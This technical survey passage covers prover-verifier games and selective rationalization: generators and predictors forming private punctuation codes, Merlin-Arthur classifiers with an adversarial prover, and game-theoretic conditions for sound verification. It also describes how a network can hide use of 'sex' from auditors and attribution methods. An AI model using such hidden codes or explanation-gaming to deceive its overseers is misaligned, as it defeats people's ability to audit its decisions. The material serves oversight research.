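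Liu and colleagues first trained a generator only to keep its selections to 10% of each review, not to help the predictor. This in effect gave random snippets of about 14 words. A predictor trained on these snippets to judge a beer's aroma reached about 95% accuracy, while a classifier trained on full reviews scored about 58% on the same snippets. Liu and colleagues conclude that the snippets contained very little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to rely on meaningless patterns.

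The snippets probably contained more information than the 58% indicates, because that classifier had never trained on scattered fragments. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, a classifier trained on a random 10% of the words reached 65.7%, although it judged appearance rather than aroma. Even so, 95% is much more than real evidence in the snippets could plausibly explain.

Memorisation is the most likely explanation for the rest, since the predictor reached 95% on the training reviews but did much worse on new ones. A code like the comma and full stop should carry over to new reviews as long as the generator can still classify them, because it would keep selecting the same marks. If the selections really were random, there was no code to learn. The experiment shows that high training accuracy is poor evidence that the selected words justify the label, but it does not show a generator creating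 a correlation. The label-aware generator is a better example of that, because the predictor trained with it reached 87.0% on reviews outside the training set.

Liu and colleagues also test for codes more directly, with a third model that attacks the predictor. The attacker selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker only has to select a full stop from a negative one. On the three beer tasks, with about 20% of the words selected, they call the attacker's success rate against an ordinary predictor "remarkably high". The rate fell to around 50% when they also trained the predictor to resist the attacks.

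The first result shows that selected words can easily mislead the predictor, but it does not prove that the words were meaningless. Many reviews praise one thing and criticise another, so an attacker can also succeed by selecting a real complaint from a positive review.

### Three remedies

One way to prevent a private code is to train the two models separately. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) reports that later explanation methods have adopted this approach, although their explanations can still be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Three other methods still train the two models together, but add another model that works against one of them.

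**A complement predictor.** Yu and colleagues add a second predictor that tries to classify the text from the words the generator did not select. The generator minimises

$$L_{\text{selected}} + \lambda_g \max\left(L_{\text{selected}} - L_{\text{rest}} + h,\; 0\right)$$

together with penalties for long or fragmented selections. *L*_selected is the loss of the ordinary predictor, *L*_rest is the loss of the complement predictor, and *h* is the gap that the designer wants between them. Suppose *h* is 0.4. If the generator selects only a comma, the evidence stays behind and both predictors might have a loss of 0.2, which gives a penalty of 0.4 before weighting by λ_g. If the generator selects the evidence instead, the complement predictor has to guess, its loss rises to 0.69, and the penalty disappears.

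This worked well for the label-aware generator, whose precision on full reviews rose from 68.4% to 85.7%. Accuracy from the leftover words fell from 85.8% to 73.6% on the appearance sentences and from 56.6% to 29.1% on the relation task. Accuracy from the selected words changed little, going from 87.0% to 85.3% on the appearance sentences and from 75.2% to 76.2% on the relation task. Two people who saw only the leftover words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for leftover words from the original 2016 method.

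The benefit is less clear for generators without the label. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* reports that adding a complement predictor lowered the F1 score from 72.8 to 68.2 for appearance and from 51.0 to 50.3 for palate, but raised it from 65.9 to 66.7 for aroma and from 24.1 to 28.0 for film reviews.

The remedy also has a gap, in that it penalises the generator for leaving out relevant evidence but does not force the predictor to use the evidence it receives. The generator could select all the relevant phrases and add a comma or a full stop as a signal, and the predictor could then rely only on the punctuation. The remedy is not adversarial training of the verifier, because the predictor is never trained on selections designed to mislead it.

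**A counterfactual generator.** Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, do confront the verifier with misleading selections. For the claim that a review is positive, a factual generator selects words from positive reviews and a counterfactual generator selects words from negative ones. Both try to convince a discriminator, which plays the role of the verifier, that their words came from a positive review. The discriminator *d* maximises

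$$P(\text{pos})\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log d(g^f(X)) \mid \text{pos}\right] + P(\text{neg})\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - d(g^c(X))\right) \mid \text{neg}\right]$$

where *g^f*(*X*) and *g^c*(*X*) are the factual and counterfactual selections from a review *X*. A second set of models plays the same game for the claim that a review is negative.

If the factual generator selects full stops, the counterfactual generator can do the same, because negative reviews also contain them, so the discriminator learns nothing from the selection. Suppose the word "gorgeous" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. The factual generator can then select it six times as often as the counterfactual generator can. If the two classes are equally common, a selected "gorgeous" comes from a positive review 86% of the time. The factual generator therefore does best by selecting words that rarely appear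 in the other class, just as token 1 was the only reliable signal for a bit of 1.

In practice, Chang and colleagues use one network for both generators and tell it the true label. The result is close to the prover of Anil and colleagues that always argues for "yes". To prove that the game leads to informative words, Chang and colleagues ignore word order and assume that words occur independently within each class, which is not true of real text.

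Chang and colleagues tested the method by comparing its selections with human annotations, which is only an indirect test for private codes between the models. It gave the best results on five of six beer and hotel tasks. On the aroma task, its F1 score was 40.1, against 57.3 for the original method. They suggest that the passages people marked for aroma often mix praise and criticism, whereas their generators select words that support only one side.

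**An attacker whose finds count as uninformative.** Liu and colleagues turn their attacker into part of the training. The attacker and the predictor minimise

$$\text{attacker: } H\left(1 - Y,\; f_p(f_a(X))\right) \qquad\qquad \text{predictor: } H\left(Y,\; f_p(f_g(X))\right) + H\left([\tfrac12, \tfrac12],\; f_p(f_a(X))\right)$$

*H* is the cross-entropy, a loss that is smallest when the prediction matches the target. *f_g*, *f_a* and *f_p* are the generator, attacker and predictor. The attacker is trained to make the predictor output the wrong label. The predictor learns to assign 50% to each class when given the attacker's selection. The generator trains only on the first term of the predictor's loss.

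An obvious worry is that the attacker will select real evidence from mixed reviews and train the predictor to ignore it. Liu and colleagues calculate how confident the predictor would remain. Suppose a positive phrase appears in a share *P*₁ of positive reviews and *P*₂ of negative ones, that the generator selects it whenever it appears in a positive review, and that the attacker does the same in negative reviews. With equally many reviews of each class, the probability that the predictor assigns to "positive" settles at

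$$\frac{P_1 + \tfrac12 P_2}{P_1 + P_2}$$

The predictor's confidence is at least 75% whenever the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. If the phrase appears in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, the confidence is 95%.

By the same formula, a full stop that appears in every review also ends up at 75%, so the remedy only partly removes the code's influence on the prediction. In the game of Chang and colleagues it would fall to 50%, because their discriminator learns to treat the counterfactual selections as false, whereas Liu and colleagues' predictor learns to treat the attacker's selections as neutral. Training with the attacker still pushes the generator away from the code, because the full stop produces a loss of 0.29, compared with 0.05 for a phrase that earns 95% confidence.

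The selections improved in practice, with F1 scores rising by 0.9 to 9.0 points over the original method in nine tests on beer reviews. Each of these text experiments used a single random seed, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all nine. On reviews of hotel service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.0%.

If a verifier had to accept or reject claims, an attacker success rate of around 50% would be bad, because the verifier would accept about half of the false ones. Here the rate partly reflects the design, since the predictor must choose one of two classes even when it has learned to be unsure. The attacker had also trained alongside the predictor, so the test does not show how a predictor that had stopped learning would fare against a new attacker. Merlin-Arthur classifiers pair a classifier with one helpful and one hostile selector, and are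 evaluated partly on their resistance to the hostile one.

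## Measuring honesty with a second, hostile prover

One way to test whether a selected feature is real evidence is to check what fraction of the other inputs containing it belong to the same class. This rarely works in practice, because a phrase or image patch large enough to be informative may occur only once in a dataset. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) instead estimate that fraction from two error rates measured on a test set.

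The system takes its name from the Merlin-Arthur protocol, a type of interactive proof. Arthur, the verifier, has to classify an input from a small part of it, such as a few pixels. Merlin, a cooperative prover, picks a part that should lead Arthur to the right class. Morgana, an adversarial prover, picks a part that should lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur does not know which of them sent the part, and may answer "don't know".

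Chang and colleagues had already paired a helpful selector with a hostile one. But their proof assumed that all players play optimally and gave no measure of how far a real system falls short of that.

### From sea and sky to boats and islands

Suppose the images show either a boat or an island, and both kinds contain sea and sky equally often. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can agree on a private code in which Merlin sends a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Adding Morgana breaks the code in four steps:

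1. Morgana sends a patch of sky from a boat image, and Arthur wrongly answers "island".
2. Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
3. Merlin's patches look just like Morgana's, so Arthur stops answering those too.
4. Merlin switches to patches that show the boat or the island itself. Morgana cannot find a piece of boat in an island image, so Arthur can safely accept one as evidence.

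Arthur's loss combines its performance against the two provers:

$$L = (1-\gamma)\left(-\log A(M(x))_{c}\right) + \gamma\left(-\log\left[A(\widehat{M}(x))_{c} + A(\widehat{M}(x))_{0}\right]\right)$$

Merlin selects the feature *M*(*x*) from the input *x*, and Morgana selects *M̂*(*x*). *A* gives the probability Arthur assigns to each possible answer, where *c* is the true class and 0 is "don't know". On Morgana's features, Arthur does equally well by giving the right answer or abstaining. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much Morgana counts.

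If Merlin sends a sea patch from every boat image, Morgana sends one from every island image, and the two classes are equally common, Arthur minimizes its loss by assigning a probability of 1 − γ to "boat". That probability falls from 100% at γ = 0 to 33% at γ = 0.67. "Don't know" can become Arthur's most probable answer once γ exceeds 0.5, which is consistent with Wäldchen and colleagues keeping γ above that value in their experiments.

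### What the two error rates guarantee

Wäldchen and colleagues measure the quality of Merlin's features by their average precision. This is the probability that a random input belongs to the same class as a second input, drawn at random from those that contain the feature Merlin selected from the first. (Elsewhere, precision usually means the share of accepted claims that are true.) With two equally common classes, a patch of sea has a precision of 0.5, and a patch of boat has a precision close to 1.

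Their main theorem, for problems with two classes, gives a lower bound:

$$\Pr(M) \;\ge\; 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{r}{1 - \varepsilon_c + r/B} \qquad\text{with}\qquad r = \frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

- Pr(*M*) is the average precision of Merlin's features.
- ε_c is the completeness error, the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur.
- ε_s is the soundness error, the share of inputs on which Morgana gets a wrong answer. It is a false-acceptance rate measured with one particular Morgana. Both errors refer to whichever class has the higher rate.
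- κ is the *asymmetric feature correlation*. It is large when a set of features is crowded into a few inputs of one class but spread over many inputs of the other.
- α is the *relative success rate*, Morgana's success rate divided by Merlin's. It counts only inputs that contain a feature with which Merlin can convince Arthur.
- *B* is the size of the more common class divided by the size of the rarer one.
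- *r* is the soundness error after adjustment for κ and α. It grows as κ rises or α falls.

The table gives the bound for some example values, with *B* = 1 throughout.

| ε_c | ε_s | κ | α | Average precision is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 6 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 |

In the last row, Morgana always succeeds, as the dishonest provers did against the verifiers that Anil and colleagues trained cooperatively. Arthur still classifies 95% of inputs correctly with Merlin's help, but the bound is below 0.5, the value a worthless feature would reach.

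The guarantee also weakens faster than precision falls. Deciding between two equally likely classes takes one bit of information. A precision of 0.90 guarantees that Merlin's features carry at least 0.53 bits on average, but a precision of 0.71 guarantees only 0.13.

The bound applies to any trained set of players, even if training has not reached an equilibrium. Its weakness is that κ and α generally cannot be measured, although ε_c, ε_s and *B* can.

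### Checking the bound on handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using the pairs 2 and 4, and 6 and 9. These images are so simple that the same group of pixels recurs in several of them, so they could measure precision directly by counting. For example, one feature that Merlin selected from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s.

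Assuming κ and α were not extreme, the bound was always below the measured precision. It was close when Merlin could send many pixels but much too low when Merlin could send very few, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits when the features were small, and the theorem uses the error rate of the worse class. The result is encouraging, but a bound that holds on two pairs of digits could still fail on data with a larger κ.

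They also trained Merlin and Arthur on five digits without Morgana, and calculated how much information must have come from Merlin's choice of pixels rather than from the pixels themselves. If the five digits are equally common, a feature that is uninformative about the class leaves 2.32 bits of uncertainty. If Arthur is still wrong only 5% of the time, at most 0.39 bits remain, so Merlin's choice must have conveyed at least 1.9 bits.

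Without Morgana, this hidden information kept Arthur's error rate low even when the selected pixels revealed little. With Morgana, the hidden information dropped to zero. Arthur then made more errors when Merlin could send only a few pixels, because some of the accuracy in the cooperative runs had come from the hidden information.

### Hiding "sex" in census data

Another experiment tested whether an employer could use such a system to discriminate in secret. Wäldchen and colleagues took the UCI Census Income dataset, which lists attributes such as education and working hours, and trained Arthur to accept men and reject women. Merlin could send one attribute per person, and a penalty β discouraged it from sending "sex".

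| Weight on Morgana (γ) | Penalty (β) | What Merlin sent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | "sex" | Arthur discriminates successfully |
| 0 | 3.5 | "education" for men, "hours per week" for women | Arthur discriminates successfully, but Morgana can fool it by switching the two |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | "sex" | Arthur discriminates successfully |
| 0.67 | 10 | other attributes | accuracy falls to 0.45 |

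In the second row, an auditor reading Merlin's messages would see only education and working hours, two apparently reasonable grounds for a hiring decision. The code works like the comma and the full stop in the product reviews. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana in at least 90% of cases, Merlin could no longer both hide "sex" and keep accuracy high.

Because Arthur can answer "don't know", 50% is the wrong comparison for the score of 0.45. Wäldchen and colleagues make that comparison when they describe the score as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination stopped. Morgana could get a wrong answer from Arthur in at most 10% of cases, so most of the remaining 55% of cases were probably abstentions, and Arthur may still have sorted a large minority of people correctly.

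For comparison, they tried to hide "sex" from six common methods that explain a finished network by scoring how much each attribute mattered. An ordinary network without access to "sex" could guess it with 75% accuracy. For each method, they trained a network that had access to "sex" but also learned to keep that attribute's score low. These networks predicted "sex" with more than 98% accuracy, and none of the six methods strongly highlighted it.

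The Merlin-Arthur result depended on removing two attributes, marital status and relationship, which are closely tied to sex. When Wäldchen and colleagues put them back, Merlin avoided "sex" under the stronger penalty and Arthur still reached 71%, mostly by using "relationship". This is consistent with the theorem, because "relationship" carries information about a person's sex. The method can reveal what a decision is based on, but someone still has to judge whether that basis is acceptable.

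### Where the guarantee breaks down

A set of 14 images shows why the bound needs κ. The first class has six images that each show a different fish, and one image that shows six different fruits. The second class has six images that each show a different one of those fruits, and one image that shows all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so each has a precision of 0.5 and on its own gives no information about the class.

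Merlin can nevertheless send a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. Arthur classifies 12 of the 14 images correctly, and Morgana can fool it only on the two crowded ones, so both error rates are 1/7. The correlation κ is 6, because all six fish share an image in one class and none do in the other, and the theorem correctly gives a bound of 0.36. Someone who assumed κ was 1 would calculate a bound of 0.71 and believe the features were informative. With 100 kinds of fish and fruit, both error rates would drop to about 1% while the precision stayed at 0.5.

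Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ cannot exceed the number of features an input contains. For image patches of a fixed size, that limit is roughly the number of pixels, which is too high to be useful. At κ = 100, with both error rates at 0.05, the lower bound on average precision falls to 0.11.

They suspect that a large κ would be hard to exploit in practice, because Merlin and Arthur would have to find the right features and the trick would have to work on new data. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) supports part of this. It proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find the least informative features that meet given targets for completeness and soundness. Under a further conjecture, no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor of about *m*^(1/8) of the worst case, where *m* is the number of possible features.

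This offers limited reassurance, because for a million features the factor is only about 5.6, ignoring constants. The proof also concerns the hardest possible datasets. Wäldchen points out that classification is equally hard in the worst case, yet neural networks can do it on real data.

The relative success rate α raises a separate problem, because Morgana may be unable to find a misleading feature that exists. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with images whose few non-zero pixels add up to a fixed number. Each has a counterpart in the other class that contains the same pixels among many others. Merlin can send the non-zero pixels, but Morgana has to search the counterpart for a group with the right sum, which is known to be computationally hard. Arthur scores 100% and Morgana hardly ever succeeds, although the pixels Merlin sends for the first class are worthless as evidence.

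With few attributes, Morgana can try every selection. For example, there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven attributes out of 14. For images or long texts, the guarantee depends on Morgana searching about as well as Merlin. An auditor with less computing power than the company under audit could therefore measure a low ε_s when the true value is higher.

### From pixels to concepts

The original experiments used small datasets, and a scattering of pixels is hard to interpret. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2026) moves the game from pixels to concepts. For photographs, an existing model called CLIP first scores how well an image matches each of 10,000 common words and phrases. Merlin and Morgana then each select 32 of these concepts, and Arthur classifies the image from the selected scores alone. For a cowboy hat, Merlin's most frequent choices included "fedora", "cowgirl"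 and "rodeo".

They tested the system on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories), ImageNet-1k (photographs in 1,000 categories) and COCOLogic (photographs classified by logical rules about their contents). Completeness is Arthur's accuracy when given Merlin's selection, and soundness is how often Arthur avoids a wrong answer when given Morgana's. The last column comes from separate runs in which Arthur trained only on Merlin's selections. All figures are percentages.

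| Dataset | Pixel version: completeness | Concept version: completeness | Concept version: soundness | Soundness with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3 | 83.3 | 99.99 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet-1k | 35.1 | 67.0 | 99.94 | 10.4 |
| COCOLogic | 42.6 | 75.4 | 97.9 | 51.8 |

The last column shows the main finding from 2021 again, on a much larger scale. A verifier trained only with a helpful prover gave a wrong answer to about 90% of Morgana's selections on ImageNet. Giving Morgana some weight fixed this and barely reduced completeness. Even a small weight was enough, presumably because Merlin had plenty of informative concepts to switch to.

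The limit of 32 concepts reduced accuracy more. Before the game began, Arthur could use all 10,000 scores and reached 86.0% on CIFAR-100 and 77.1% on ImageNet. With Merlin's selection, its accuracy was 2.6 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 10.0 points lower on ImageNet.

The near-perfect soundness figures need some caution because they measure Arthur's resistance to the kind of Morgana network it trained with. If that Morgana was weak, the figures overstate Arthur's soundness, and no experiment tested this by training a new opponent against a frozen Arthur. Wäldchen and colleagues had found that when Arthur is hard to fool, a Morgana network can get worse at fooling it during training and then need time to recover, whereas an optimiser that searches each image separately can find a weakness at once.

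The two-class theorem is also of little use for interpreting these results. Turan and colleagues apply it to one category at a time, against all the others, and do not calculate the bound for their experiments. On ImageNet the bound would be nearly meaningless. When one category makes up a thousandth of the images, a worthless feature has an average precision of 0.998, since two random images almost always both belong to "everything else". Because Arthur misses about a third of the images, the bound for a typical category could not exceed 0.67.

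Morgana is also little help against a misleading pattern that holds throughout the training set. Turan and colleagues used computer-generated scenes in which an irrelevant property, such as the colour of a cube, matched the class during training but not in the test. With three classes and no exceptions to the pattern, their system scored 94.2% on the test, while a similar classifier trained without provers scored 95.0%. After they added 105 training images that broke the pattern, their system scored 97.1% and the other classifier 94.8%. The game seems to help a verifier use counterexamples, but the training data must already contain them.

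### Removing the evidence from a document

Parcalabescu's *Bounding Hallucinations* describes how the German company Aleph Alpha adapted the method to language models that answer questions from documents. Arthur is the language model. Merlin keeps the sentences that support the correct answer and hides others, while Morgana hides the decisive sentences and leaves text that still looks relevant. If a contract requires the buyer to report a defect within ten working days, Morgana might hide that clause and leave the one requiring written notice.

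Both provers choose sentences using a program rather than a trained network. The program hides one sentence at a time, measures how much the probability of the correct answer falls, and ranks the sentences by the size of that fall. Merlin and Morgana take sentences from opposite ends of this ranking, which the program recalculates as Arthur learns.

Soundness is stricter here than in the image experiments, because Arthur has to abstain on Morgana's version. Even a correct answer counts as a failure, since without the evidence the model must be relying on memory or guessing. Across five question-answering benchmarks, training with both provers reduced wrong answers to questions with insufficient evidence by 18 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

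Parcalabescu argues that an imperfect choice of sentences can only make the guarantee more cautious. This is true when Morgana leaves the evidence in by mistake, because Arthur's correct answer then lowers the score. It is less clear when Morgana hides the evidence but leaves nothing that might tempt Arthur to answer wrongly, since abstaining is then easy and the score may be too high. This Morgana can only hide sentences, so the results do not show how Arthur would respond to a prover that writes a false argument.

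## Which training games lead to sound verification

Training a verifier with a prover that sometimes argues for false claims is not enough to make it sound, because soundness also depends on which side commits to a strategy first and whether that side commits before or after learning which claim is at issue. With the same two losses, one order of play produces honest proofs, while another produces a prover whose messages carry no information.

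### Eight orders of play

Anil and colleagues consider a prover that always argues for "yes" and compare the orders in which the prover's strategy, the verifier's strategy and the instance can be chosen. The prover's strategy fixes what it sends for every input, and the verifier's fixes how it answers every combination of input and message. The instance is a particular input, such as the number 97, together with its correct answer. Either side can choose its strategy first, or both can choose at the same time, and the instance can come before, between or after their choices, which makes eight games. The table gives the paper's conclusion about each.

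| Order of play | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | yes | yes | none |
| Verifier, instance, prover | yes | yes | none |
| Both at once, then instance | yes | no | coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, instance | no | no | flood-the-zone |
| Prover, instance, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |
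| Instance, then both at once | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, verifier, prover | no | no | trivial verifier |
| Instance, prover, verifier | no | no | trivial verifier |

In the last four games, the verifier sees the instance before it chooses its rule. If the number is 97, it can choose the rule "always answer no", which has zero loss on 97 but would fail on 91. It therefore has no incentive to learn division. The "no" in the first column looks too strong for these games, because a verifier that divides also has zero loss on 97, so the good protocol should be an equilibrium as well. The problem is that useless rules are also equilibria.

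Ordinary training mostly avoids this failure because one network has to answer thousands of different inputs, but a verifier that has memorised the answers to its training problems comes close to it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024) and Kim and Lee train their language-model provers and verifiers on separate sets of mathematics problems, so the verifier never scores a prover on a problem whose answer it learned in training.

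### Why a leading prover stops informing the verifier

Now suppose the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier chooses its strategy in response, and only then does the instance appear. The verifier's best response is to assign "yes" the probability that the claim is true, given the message and the prover's strategy. If true and false claims are equally common, these probabilities average 50% across all messages, and the prover can control only how widely they spread around that average.

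Spreading the verifier's probabilities apart hurts the prover, because lowering a probability increases the negative logarithm by more than raising it by the same amount decreases it. Suppose the prover that sent token 5 in 90% of cases where *x* was 1 and in 10% of cases where *x* was 0 otherwise sends token 8. The verifier assigns "1" a probability of 90% after token 5 and 10% after token 8. Each token arrives half the time, so the prover's average loss is (0.11 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.20. If the prover always sends token 8 instead, the verifier stays at 50% and the prover's loss is 0.69. If the prover were completely honest, the verifier would rule out "1" in half the cases and the prover's loss would be infinite.

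Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media strategy of spreading so much disinformation that people can no longer tell what is true. Their Theorem 1 states that an equilibrium of a game led by the prover is neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete and sound protocol.

The result depends on the shape of the prover's loss. Any strictly convex loss would discourage the prover in the same way. But if the loss were one minus the probability of "yes", it would average 0.5 whatever the prover sent, and the prover would have no reason to prefer silence to honesty. Letting the prover lead is also not always a mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) does so by design, in a game with different payoffs.

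### A verifier that ignores the prover

If the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, before the instance is given, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium (Theorem 3), but so are some useless ones. Suppose the verifier assigns 50% probability to "composite" whatever it receives, and the prover sends 0 for every number. They can do better only by changing together, because the verifier would ignore any factors the prover found, and learning to divide wouldn't help a verifier that never receives a factor. Anil and colleagues call this the coordination problem.

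The prover's head start on FindThePlus made this less likely, as did updating the verifier several times per prover update, especially early in training.

### Why it helps when the verifier commits first

When the verifier leads, the prover plays its best reply to the verifier's strategy. On the erasure task, with both bits equally common, a verifier that accepts tokens 1 and 5 will receive token 5 whenever *x* is 0, so it will be wrong half the time. A verifier that rejects everything is also wrong half the time. If the verifier accepts only token 1, the prover's best reply is to send token 1 whenever it can, and the verifier makes no mistakes.

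Theorem 2 generalises this. Anil and colleagues assume that the verifier has at least one perfect rule available, meaning one that is both complete and sound. Suppose the verifier picks an imperfect rule instead. If the rule is incomplete, there is a true claim that no prover can get accepted. If it is unsound, there is a false claim that some prover can get accepted, and the prover in this game will do so because it always argues for "yes". In both cases the verifier has a positive loss. A perfect rule would reduce the loss to zero, so a verifier that anticipates the prover's reply would switch to one. An imperfect rule therefore cannot be part of an equilibrium.

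Conversely, when the verifier follows a perfect rule and the prover sends valid proofs, neither can gain by changing strategy. The verifier already has zero loss, and the prover gets every true claim accepted and cannot get a false one accepted.

The argument works whether the prover chooses its strategy before or after it sees the instance. The first case corresponds to attacking a frozen verifier with a retrained prover, and the second to attacking it with messages optimised for a known instance. Anil and colleagues describe both attacks as ways to check whether a trained verifier has reached the equilibrium of a game in which it chooses its strategy first.

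The theorem also needs every input to occur with some probability, because the verifier is not penalized for mistakes on inputs that never arise. It covers only the provers that the game allows. Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar result for a prover that plays both a helpful and a sneaky role, assuming the prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Their definition of soundness covers sneaky provers from the same family of models as the helpful one, so a verifier that meets it could still be fooled by a stronger kind of model. Kim and Lee prove another version for a model that rewrites a fixed model's solutions into a form that is easier to check.

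### One training step on the erasure task

These theorems describe where the games can settle. To find out whether training gets there, Anil and colleagues analyse gradient descent on the erasure task. They group all the free tokens into one, since both players can treat them alike, which leaves the prover with two numbers to learn:

- *a* is the probability that it sends token 1 when *x* is 1, and so proves a true claim.
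- *b* is the probability that it sends token 0 when *x* is 0, and so admits that its claim is false.

In all other cases the prover sends the free token. The verifier learns much faster than the prover, so at each step it has already found its best response to the prover's current strategy. A smoothing term λ keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain. Without λ, the verifier would assign zero probability to "1" after token 0, and the prover's loss would be infinite.

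Take *a* = *b* = 0.5 and λ = 0.1. The probabilities that the verifier assigns to "1" after token 1, token 0 and the free token are

$$q_1 = \frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda} = 0.917 \qquad q_0 = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda} = 0.083 \qquad q_2 = \frac{1-a+\lambda(2-a-b)}{(2-a-b)(1+2\lambda)} = 0.5$$

The prover's loss, added up over the two inputs, is

$$\mathcal{L}(a,b) = -a\ln q_1 - b\ln q_0 - (2-a-b)\ln q_2$$

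In simultaneous play, the prover treats the verifier's three probabilities as fixed. The gradients, which give the change in loss per unit increase in *a* or *b*, are then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = \ln\frac{q_2}{q_1} = -0.61 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \ln\frac{q_2}{q_0} = +1.79$$

Gradient descent lowers the loss by raising *a* and lowering *b*, so the prover proves true claims more often and admits false ones less often.

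When the prover leads, its gradient also accounts for the verifier's reaction. If the prover sends token 1 more often when *x* is 1, a larger share of the remaining free tokens will come from cases where *x* is 0. The verifier will then rely on the free token less, which hurts the prover every time it uses one. This adds 0.83 to the gradient for *a*. Sending token 0 more often has the opposite effect on the free token, which subtracts 0.83 from the gradient for *b*. The table shows the result for a step size of 0.1.

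| Game | Gradient for *a* | Gradient for *b* | *a* after one step | *b* after one step | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | −0.61 | +1.79 | 0.56 | 0.32 | *a* = 1 |
| Prover leads | +0.23 | +0.96 | 0.48 | 0.40 | *a* = *b* = 0 |

In the simultaneous game, this step makes the next one larger. The free token now comes mostly from cases where *x* is 0, so the verifier lowers *q*₂ from 0.50 to 0.41, and the gradient for *a* strengthens from −0.61 to −0.80. The prover ends up sending token 1 whenever *x* is 1, and the verifier accepts only that token (Theorem 4). When the prover leads, both gradients stay positive, so the prover ends up sending only the free tokens and neither kind of informative message (Theorem 5).

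The simultaneous prover's loss rises from 1.98 to 2.57, compared with 1.39 for a prover that leads. Each step lowers its loss against the current verifier, but the verifier then adapts and cancels the gain. A prover that could predict how its messages would change the verifier would have an incentive to stop sending proofs, even in a game not designed to let it lead. Standard gradient methods do not look ahead in this way.

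Theorem 4 also requires the prover to start by sending every permitted token at least occasionally. This gives the verifier a chance to learn what token 1 means, which rules out the coordination problem. For the two games that the verifier leads, Anil and colleagues report convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium.

### When no perfect rule exists

Theorem 2 assumes that the verifier has a rule that is never wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that a verifier that must never accept a false claim can't use conversation to check any kind of claim that it couldn't check from a single written proof. Interactive proofs can check more because they allow a small chance of error, as in the residue protocol, where a liar can succeed by guessing correctly.

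Their Proposition 7 shows that equilibria and valid protocols no longer coincide once such errors are allowed. They call a protocol valid if its two error probabilities add up to less than 1. They construct a problem that has a valid protocol, but where being a verifier-led equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid.

A valid protocol need not be stable, because it can stay within its permitted errors while the prover still has a better strategy. The prover could gain nothing by deviating if the verifier made no errors, but once the verifier sometimes accepts false claims, the prover may be able to raise its overall chance of acceptance by changing its messages.

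It is not sufficient because the verifier minimises an average. Suppose it can either run an imperfect check or accept everything. The check passes 80% of true claims and, whatever the prover sends, 30% of false ones. If 99% of claims are true, the check is wrong 20.1% of the time, while accepting everything is wrong only 1% of the time. Accepting everything therefore gives a lower average error, but no protection against false claims. The counterexample in the proof is similar. One true input is much more common than the others, and the verifier can get it right only by accepting claims almost indiscriminately.

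Theorem 8 repairs the correspondence by changing the losses. It also lets the two sides exchange several rounds of messages. In simplified notation, the new losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_v = \varepsilon_c + \varepsilon_s \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_p = \varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_s$$

Here ε_c is the verifier's highest probability of wrongly rejecting any true claim, and ε_s is its highest probability of wrongly accepting any false claim. How common each claim is no longer matters. The imperfect check now gives the verifier a loss of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which is lower than the loss of 0 + 1 = 1 from accepting everything. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if a problem has a valid proof system, its valid systems are exactly the approximate equilibria of this game when the verifier commits to its strategy first.

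In the theorem's approximate equilibrium, the prover can fall short of its best reply by up to one minus the smallest total error that any valid system achieves. If that error is 0.1, the prover can fall short by almost 0.9 and still count as being in equilibrium. The theorem therefore separates systems with a total error below 1 from the rest, which is a low bar for a verifier in use.

In the classical theory that bar is enough, because the verifier can repeat the protocol. If it runs the imperfect check 100 times with fresh randomness and accepts claims that pass at least 55 times, both kinds of error fall below one in 100,000. Repetition only helps if the verifier's mistakes vary from run to run, and a trained network that always gives the same answer to the same message would make the same mistake all 100 times.

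### Average loss and worst-case loss

A dishonest prover may be able to choose both the message it sends and the claim it makes. The adversarial prover of Anil and colleagues chooses only its messages, because the inputs are random. A model that writes code and then argues that the code is correct chooses both.

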